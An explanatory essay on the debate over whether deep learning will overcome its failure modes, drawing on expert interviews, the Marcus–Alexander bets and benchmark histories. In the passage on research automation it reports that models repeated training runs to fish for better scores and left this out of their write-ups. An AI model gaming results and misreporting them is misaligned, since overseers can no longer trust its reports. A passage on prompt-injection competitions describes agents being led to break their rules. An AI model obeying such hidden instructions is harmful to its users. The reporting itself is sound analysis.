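# Will Deep Learning Keep Overcoming Its Failures? Track-Record Arguments and Principled Limits

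## What is the disagreement about?

Deep learning is a method of building computer systems by training artificial neural networks that have many layers. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in data at an input layer, passes them through a series of hidden layers and outputs an answer, such as a label for a photograph, a move in Go or the next word of a sentence. Millière (2024) explains in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* that having many layers allows a network to build complex concepts out of simpler features.

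Nobody sets the weights by hand. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss function measures how far its output lies from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and the training program uses it to move each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

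new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Training is "end to end" when it adjusts the whole system, from the output back to the raw input. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), language software before 2018 passed text through a chain of modules, such as one to split it into sentences and another to tag parts of speech, and programmers had to code or train many of these separately. End-to-end training replaces the chain with one network. The best-known result is the language model, a network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

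Much of the progress has come from scaling, which means giving a model more parameters (chiefly weights), more data or more computing power while leaving the basic method alone. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computation behind leading systems grew by ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, between 2010 and 2020. Researchers have also fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing budget, and these had held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. But a language model's loss is an average over a great deal of text, so predicting it well is not enough to predict which tasks the model will get right. The curves also do not settle how long the gains will last, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats as an open question.

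A failure mode is a kind of task or condition on which a system goes wrong in a recognisable, repeatable way. Millière gives an example from tests of whether language models can reason about other people's minds. In a false-belief task, a character in a story believes something that the reader knows to be untrue, and the reader has to work out what the character thinks or will do. In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 reasoned about such stories roughly as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the task that left the required reasoning intact, and the model went wrong. The failure mode is this pattern of errors, so a correct answer to any single one of Ullman's stories would not remove it.

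### The two arguments

People who hear of such a pattern tend to reach for one of two general arguments about what will happen next. The optimistic one appeals to history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it bluntly in a long essay that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised: sceptics have claimed year after year that deep learning would not manage one thing or another, events have quickly proved them wrong, and so "you should never bet against deep learning." Set out in steps, the track-record argument runs:

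1. Deep learning systems have repeatedly failed at some kind of task, and critics have said that the method could not master it.
2. In nearly all of those cases, later deep learning systems did master it.
3. Today's failures are like those earlier ones in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore deep learning will probably overcome today's failures too.

Aschenbrenner supplies the first two premises and the conclusion. The third premise is usually left unstated, but without it the track record shows only that other problems were overcome. The conclusion also needs the word "probably" because the argument is inductive. Its premises could all be true and the next failure could still be permanent.

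The pessimistic argument does not depend on history at all. It starts from something that all deep learning systems have in common:

1. Every deep learning system has a certain property.
2. No system with that property can do a certain task beyond a certain level, whatever data, computing power or refinement it receives.
3. Therefore no deep learning system can do that task beyond that level.

This argument is deductive, so if both premises hold, no number of past successes counts against the conclusion. An optimist has to challenge a premise, and there are many grounds for doing so. The property must belong even to systems that nobody has built yet. The impossibility must also follow from the property itself, because a long list of disappointing test results would only be a track-record argument against deep learning.

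Claims of this form appear regularly. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) uses the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good scientific theory is hard to vary, and argues that deep learning will never be able to do some of the extrapolation that such theories make possible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists five failures of language models that it says persist under scaling, including hallucination (producing fluent falsehoods) and degraded reasoning. It traces them to computability theory, information theory and statistics. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on reliability for every task in which a model generates output. The ceiling depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve.

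Majumdar's result also shows why a proven limit may matter less than it sounds. If a request leaves out facts needed to answer it, neither a model nor a person who has read only that request can answer it reliably. A pessimist who argues from "deep learning cannot do this" to "deep learning will fall short of people" also needs the premise that people can do it and that human-level ability requires it.

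### Three claims that get run together

Take the altered false-belief stories again. Someone who says that deep learning will get past this problem might mean any of the following.

- The single-failure claim: a later model will answer these particular stories correctly.
- The whole-kind claim: later models will handle every alteration of this sort, including ones that nobody has written yet.
- The no-barrier claim: neither this failure nor any other will stop deep learning short of human ability.

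The whole-kind claim implies the single-failure claim, but not the reverse. A developer can fix the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness, even by accident if the examples end up in the training data. The no-barrier claim could be true even if some whole-kind claims are false, since a system might keep a few odd, permanent weaknesses and still match people across the range of their work, much as people keep seeing optical illusions. It could also be false even if every known failure disappeared, because an obstacle nobody has met yet might still prevent systems from matching people.

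Optimists tend to cite individual tests that deep learning once failed and now passes, and to conclude that it faces no barrier. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's pioneers, had gone further in November 2020, saying that deep learning would "be able to do everything". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic who has debated such questions with the blogger Scott Alexander, recalls Hinton's remark in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and says he seriously doubts it.

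Pessimists usually concede the claim about individual failures but dispute one or both of the other claims. Marcus had conjectured in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge", since it lacked ways to represent causal relations and had no obvious means of logical inference. Five years later, in *Deep Learning* (2018), he granted major advances in speech recognition, translation and board games but held that many of his concerns still stood. He thus denies the no-barrier claim for deep learning on its own, but allows that deep learning could be one component of something larger. The paper on Deutsch's principle also predicts that the method will go a long way as data and computing power grow, but rejects one kind of extrapolation. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, concede that the field has proved sceptics wrong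 before but deny that this predicts the future.

So when an optimist points to a newly solved test, this often refutes something the pessimist never said. New mistakes by the latest model don't refute the no-barrier claim either, because that claim is about what the method can eventually achieve and is compatible with any number of mistakes along the way.

### What 25 experts said

Slogans reveal little about the reasons behind them, and surveys of researchers do not help much either. The best-known survey at the time, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years of 2016. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that it would happen within a decade to a 10 per cent chance by the end of the century, but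 the figures could not show the researchers' reasons.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, studied the reasons instead. She interviewed 25 experts between 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. They were eight machine learning researchers, seven other computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer, and they ranged from doctoral students to professors. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and loosely followed a script, with questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. The benchmark was "high-level machine intelligence", which Cremer defined as an algorithmic system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work.

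She chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments rather than as a representative sample, so the study cannot show how common any view was. Most of them worked in or around London, Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and one person conducted all the interviews and coded all the answers. These weaknesses would invalidate an opinion poll but are tolerable in a catalogue of arguments.

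The interviewees named 40 limitations. A shorter list from the same interviews, published in Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), includes constructing grammatical sentences, understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight, finding mathematical proofs, learning from small amounts of data, learning continuously as new data arrive, and conscious perception. These limitations differ in kind. Grammar is a skill that anyone can test. Learning from little data is a matter of efficiency, and a system that can't do it may still reach the same skill by training on more data. Conscious perception has no agreed test, so neither side could count it in a track record. Cremer also kept each expert's own wording, so several entries may describe the same problem under different names.

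Some limitations may also be linked because the abilities involved depend on one another. Cremer and Whittlestone mapped which abilities might depend on which others, and two stood out as supporting many of the rest: forming abstract, symbol-like representations, and a flexible memory that can store, retrieve and revise what the system has learned. The map was their own preliminary guess, not the experts' judgment. If it is even roughly right, though, the failures are not independent, and a dozen of them might persist or disappear together depending on whether a single obstacle is overcome.

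Cremer identified five "origins of disagreement" in the interviews. An issue qualified when optimists and pessimists used it to support opposite conclusions.

- Abstraction: do present networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation: does the way networks handle new data justify optimism?
- Explanatory models: is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compact causal models of the world with deep learning?
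- Planning: will training in sufficiently complex environments produce long-term, hierarchical planning?
- Intervention: does deep learning need to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can it do so?

Leech and colleagues add a sixth question, whether deep learning will become able to learn from a handful of examples, as people do. All six are scientific questions on which evidence can accumulate.

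The optimists among Cremer's interviewees were impressed by how well trained networks performed on test data and by how they learned useful representations without built-in human expertise. They expected more data and computing power to bring further gains, and thought that new skills such as reasoning might emerge from scale alone. Some found it plausible that the basic discoveries had already been made and that trial and error would be enough from there, even without a good theory of why deep learning works. When pessimists pointed to a missing ability, optimists replied either that deep learning could acquire it or that intelligence did not require it. The second reply is legitimate, but it makes the claim that deep learning faces no barrier harder to test, because any persistent failure can be reclassified as one that doesn't matter for intelligence.

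Like every interviewee, the pessimists thought deep learning was useful. But they believed that essential insights were missing, and they often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence. They considered scaling infeasible or wasteful because each new feature seemed to require a disproportionate amount of extra data. They saw past successes as weak evidence of future ones, since the field might have solved the easiest problems first. One compared the expectation of continued progress to religious faith. If the easiest problems were solved first, the remaining ones are unlike them, contrary to the unstated premise of the track-record argument. This doesn't establish a principled limit, because researchers may still solve the harder problems and find the missing insights.

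Both camps believed their own view took better account of uncertainty. One optimist complained that anyone who put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 0.1 per cent must be almost certain that many reasonable models of the world were wrong.

Cremer did not judge who was right, and she states that her study cannot show how many of the 40 limitations are real or how fundamental they are. She also warns that the definition of deep learning will change, and reports that her interviewees already disagreed about it. Suppose a future system pairs a neural network with a conventional program that checks its work, and succeeds where the network alone had failed. An optimist will count this as a success for deep learning, and a pessimist will say it proves that deep learning needed help. No experiment can settle their disagreement unless they have agreed beforehand on what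 counts as deep learning.

The interviews ended shortly before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and deep learning's record has grown greatly since then. As of December 2026, language models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Cremer's interviewees had named mathematical proof as something deep learning lacked, but in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for a century and a half. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher ("Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2", Anthropic, November 2026). Models still fail at some tasks. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October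 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

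## Which failures has deep learning overcome, and which have lasted?

Optimists can point to many failures that deep learning has overcome, while pessimists can point to a smaller number that have lasted. Both lists need careful reading, because scores often depend on who marked the answers and because developers usually changed more than the size of their models between attempts.

### Marcus's prompts

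In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of openings to sentences and short stories that GPT-2, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had continued wrongly. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two, and 24 cookies when four plates held one each. It wrote that someone who had grown up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and that a set of keys left in a pub ended up with a genie in a tower in England. Marcus regarded GPT-2 as an expensive and fair trial of the idea that a system with little built-in structure could learn to understand language from huge amounts of text. He thought the trial had failed and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

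In June 2022, Scott Alexander retried nine of these prompts on the latest version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and published the results in *My Bet* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The model counted three trophies and four cookies, matched Mykonos with Greek and Hamburg with German, and described drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle as probably fatal. It still gave the wrong location for the keys, and it gave a third of a litre as the amount of water left in a broken bottle. Two answers were debatable. One gave Spanish as the fluent language of someone raised in Trenton, New Jersey, which Alexander defended on the ground that Americans don't bother to tell each other they speak fluent English. He scored the model between five and seven out of nine. When he reworded the Trenton and keys prompts to make them plainly reasoning problems, the model got those right too. He also tried a similar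 example alongside each original, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

Marcus already had a second list of failures, from an August 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* in which he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3's solution for getting a wide table through a doorway was to saw the door in half. Alexander tested the 2022 model on six of these failures and scored it 4.5 out of six. He counted four clear successes and gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because the new continuation described this as inappropriate but then suggested that the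 court might be lenient.

Six prompts are very few, and Alexander had picked only ones that the older model got wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, retested their whole collection of prompts. In 2020 they ran 157 tests on about 80 prompts and marked 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. In 2022 they ran 80 prompts once each and got 40 successes, 32 failures and eight flawed answers, so the success rate rose from 45 to 50 per cent. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

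Much of the apparent contradiction between the two re-runs comes from their starting points. GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model got about half of a collection right purely by luck, re-running only the failures would turn about half of them into successes without any improvement in the model. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is better than that, but six prompts are too few for the difference to mean much. On the other hand, Davis and Marcus marked strictly. They failed an answer that advised a diner without a soup spoon to ask the waiter for one, because it added that a fork might do if there were no spoons. They acknowledged in the text that the 2022 model was much less prone to ridiculous answers and made subtler mistakes, but their tally doesn't show this change. The 45 per cent also doesn't show how GPT-3 did on ordinary questions, since they had designed the prompts to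 be hard and had thrown out those that a game powered by GPT-3 handled sensibly.

Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that the model had answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included the prompts in the training data. Another replied that the blog posts where the prompts circulated contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which would make them an odd source for learning the right ones. Someone who reworded a couple of the prompts found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is mild evidence against memorisation.

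Alexander credited most of this progress to size, and GPT-3 did have roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. But Davis and Marcus identify their 2022 model as text-davinci-002, which belonged to a series that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. At least some of the gain between 2020 and 2022 therefore came from a different kind of training.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* in June 2022, Marcus argued that the same kinds of mistake kept turning up, for instance in physical and social reasoning or in keeping track of objects, and that this had always mattered to him, rather than the published examples. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, telling it to reason step by step, and it answered nine months. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of such failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined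 because he expected them to succeed. In Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 some language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and might beat a ten-year-old at them.

The two men largely agreed about what the next model would do, but disagreed about what the mistakes were evidence of. Marcus took them as signs that the models lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander allowed that something like this might be missing, but pointed out that each example had gone away in a year or two without anybody adding it, so the examples could not have been good tests for it. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63. One child's score is very little evidence, but the comparison makes it harder to treat a wrong answer as proof that an ability is entirely absent.

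### A bet about pictures

Alexander made his own bet that June with a reader called Vitor about compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole correctly from its parts and the way they fit together. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just begun to produce striking pictures from written descriptions, but it muddled those with several parts. Given a description of an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without solving intelligence in general.

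Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts and let it produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, on at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every particular. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any dispute. The prompts described:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
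- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space with a fox in their arms, the fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Because some image generators refused to draw people, robots could take their place.

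| Date | Image generator | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win |

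In September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the llama, because the bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to anything. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. In a separate exercise, raters who had not seen the prompts tried to guess them from the pictures, and mistook the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella. Alexander withdrew his claim.

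People still disagreed after that about what counted as a success. Users of a prediction market had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 per cent, and were furious when Chen judged only two prompts successful. In December 2024 one user who tried Imagen 3 counted four successes, while Alexander counted three. There was much less to dispute in the last round, when ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt. Gwern accepted the ball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

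According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to get round the models' limits, then claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. His behaviour did not affect the result, since the June 2025 pictures met the original terms.

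The bet came out as Alexander predicted, but not quite for the reasons he expected. He had expected the fix within months, and had imagined that a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all the problems. The real DALL-E 3 succeeded on two prompts. Like DALL-E 2, it was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. OpenAI built 4o's image generation differently, using the same network that handles text to produce the picture piece by piece. This was still deep learning, and Vitor was wrong that solving the problems would take general intelligence. But because the design changed, the bet is poor evidence that scale alone is enough.

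In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but disputed what he concluded from it. Alexander's post had opened by describing the bet as one about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus replied that success on five prompts cannot establish mastery of a general ability. He wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. Developers can handle any known set of prompts by training on similar examples, he argued, but this does not give them a general solution. These prompts had been public for three years, and AI companies can hire many subcontractors to prepare such data.

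Marcus then looked for new failures in 4o and found some within minutes. He asked for a stage with five figures in a row, including a person missing an arm, a three-headed bear and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. All four attempts went wrong. In the first, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. 4o also misread its own picture when Marcus asked it to find the errors, and it made other mistakes when labelling the parts of things. He found half a dozen clear counterexamples in under an hour, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Drawing on cognitive psychology, he also objected that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a few correct pictures are weak evidence of how a system made them. He considered success on old prompts together with failure on new ones more informative, and took it as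 a sign that the mechanism was far from robust.

Alexander answered that 4o also handled fresh prompts of about the same difficulty, and that he had already admitted it failed on harder ones. His victory post had included a failed picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared such failures to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the model has access to the prompt throughout.

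Alexander has the better case on contamination. Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it, a prompt built much like those in the bet but not one of them. Marcus's failing prompts were both newer and harder than the ones that won the bet, so they cannot show that 4o failed because they were new. Marcus is right about mastery, since 4o failed almost at once on new and more complicated combinations. Image generators could handle more complicated descriptions in 2025 than in 2022, which is real progress, but less than Alexander's opening sentence suggested.

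### Tests that deep learning was supposed to fail

Researchers have also built formal tests around abilities that they expected neural networks to lack. One of the oldest is the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Each problem requires working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" means the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" means the suitcase. The idea was that a machine would need common sense to tell which. At the first contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58 per cent, not far above guessing. By 2019 several systems had passed 90 per cent. These were language models trained on a great deal of ordinary text and then on thousands of similar puzzles, so much of the improvement came from scale, but targeted training also helped. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022),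 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, declared the test beaten.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN test in 2018 to expose a failure of systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a known rule to new combinations. In SCAN, a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that needed short sequences and tested them on longer ones, the best result was about 21 per cent. When they taught a network the word "jump" only on its own, it almost never carried out longer commands that contained the word. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got 99.7 per cent on the longer sequences from a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, but they supplied the strategy. Their prompts showed the model how to split a command into smaller commands and solve those in order, each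 building on the last. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, the model got about 16 per cent.

A change in training made language models much better at planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about a third of the problems in 2023, and when Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it solved 97.8 per cent. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. The improvement was uneven. When the researchers replaced the familiar words in the same puzzles with unrelated ones, o1-preview solved 52.8 per cent, though earlier language models had managed at most 5 per cent on that version. It also solved fewer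 than a quarter of the puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argues that these reasoning models are better at such problems because they can check their own work, and that they are still language models, trained with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. By that account, they are part of deep learning's record.

ARC-AGI is harder to classify. François Chollet, then at Google, designed the first version in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more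 computation. The second version, released in 2025, was harder. Marcus cited it in his reply to Alexander as a test on which systems still did poorly, and that year's contest winner scored 24.03 per cent. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which the system is adjusted while it works on new puzzles. If symbolic programs contributed to the gains, Marcus could reasonably claim some of the credit.

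The first two versions measured what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls passive fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to explore. Early scores were low, at 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then examined the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls how much of its own history it sees. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead of cutting it. In OpenAI's own comparison, the score rose from 13.3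 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored much higher. It reached 62.7 per cent in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That title is too strong, since the model scored 62.7 per cent without OpenAI's software. But the 37-point gap means that a low score on a test like this may reflect the harness as much as the network.

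Whether a harness counts as part of deep learning is again a matter of definition. In 2022 Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90 per cent. He said in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he would count it as one if researchers stopped simply scaling language models and made them a component of a larger architecture, with a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements. Software that keeps a model's notes is only a small step in that direction, because the notes are ordinary text and the network still does the reasoning.

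Deep learning has advanced furthest in mathematics. GPT-2 could not count three trophies in 2020. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. In July 2026 OpenAI listed the cycle double cover conjecture among the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. The conjecture is that if removing any one line never splits a network of points and lines, the network has a collection of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s. Scale contributed to this progress, but so did reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much longer chains of thought, and programs that verify proofs line by line. Nobody has separated their effects well enough to tell how much each contributed.

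### Failures that have lasted

Fabrication is the most familiar of the lasting failures. Davis and Marcus complained in 2020 that nobody could trust what GPT-3 produced, and when Marcus graded his own predictions in 2024, he marked the charge that models fabricate authoritative nonsense as "still true". The rate has since come down. In September 2025 OpenAI published figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, got 75 per cent of the questions wrong and 24 per cent right, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 26 per cent wrong and 22 per cent right, and declined to answer 52 per cent. Fabrication fell by about two-thirds because the newer model declined far more often, even though it was no more knowledgeable. Theorists have proved that some fabrication is unavoidable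 under certain assumptions, but the actual rate can evidently change a lot.

Small, deliberate changes to an input have caused errors for longer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Superhuman systems are vulnerable too. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games although it played too badly to beat human amateurs. Tom Tseng, Wang and colleagues later tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. Language models that reason at length have a related weakness. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem could roughly triple such a model's rate of wrong answers.

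Hostile instructions hidden in documents became a practical danger when language models started reading web pages and email for people. A model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to read. In a public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3 per cent, succeeded, and most agents took most of the forbidden actions within 100 tries. Defences have since improved. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a persistent automated attacker succeeded about 1 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, which it still called a meaningful risk. Newer models may well do better.

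Security is a stricter standard than benchmark accuracy. Winograd schemas and Blocksworld measure how often a system is right on an ordinary selection of problems, so 97 per cent counts as a great success. An attacker can ignore the problems the system gets right and keep searching for ones it gets wrong. Marcus searches for counterexamples in a similar way, so he could keep finding mistakes regularly even if the system improved enormously.

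Inventing research methods belongs on the list for a different reason, which is that AI has become good at the work surrounding it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method for improving an already trained language model. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised processors and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

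On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. When the evaluators compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

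The follow-up tests suggest that a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the paper on the human technique, and the model got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also began to build it but stopped after several bad results. Neither model matched the original technique. The whole study used a single human invention as its standard of comparison, so the percentages could be quite different with another.

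Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much the same with a different method. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model usage and additional computing time to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and gave them two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the money unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The sample was small, and the graders knew that a machine had written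 the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the quality unambiguously poor.

Agents have beaten experts at narrower research jobs, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where a program can score every attempt. They do worse when they have to judge whether a line of work is worth pursuing. Later models still show the wider shortfall. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. But it is early to call weak invention a lasting failure like vulnerability to small changes, because researchers have had good tests of it for only a few months, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

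| Failure | Year noted | Present state | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns that need common sense (Winograd schemas) | 2011 | Overcome; above 90% by 2019 | Scale, plus training on similar puzzles |
| New combinations of known commands (SCAN) | 2018 | 99.7% on longer sequences in 2022, from about 21% | A large pretrained model and a strategy that people supplied |
| Unfamiliar grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1 and 2) | 2019 | Contest winner at 91.25% on version 2 in 2026, from 24.03% in 2025 | Reasoning models, adaptation at test time, symbolic methods |
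| Marcus's everyday reasoning prompts | 2020 | GPT-4 answered all 15 re-run prompts in 2023 | Scale and training to follow instructions |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2020 | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026 | Scale, reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, proof checkers |
| Pictures with several related parts | 2022 | 5 of 5 bet prompts in 2025; harder ones still failed | A new design for image generation |
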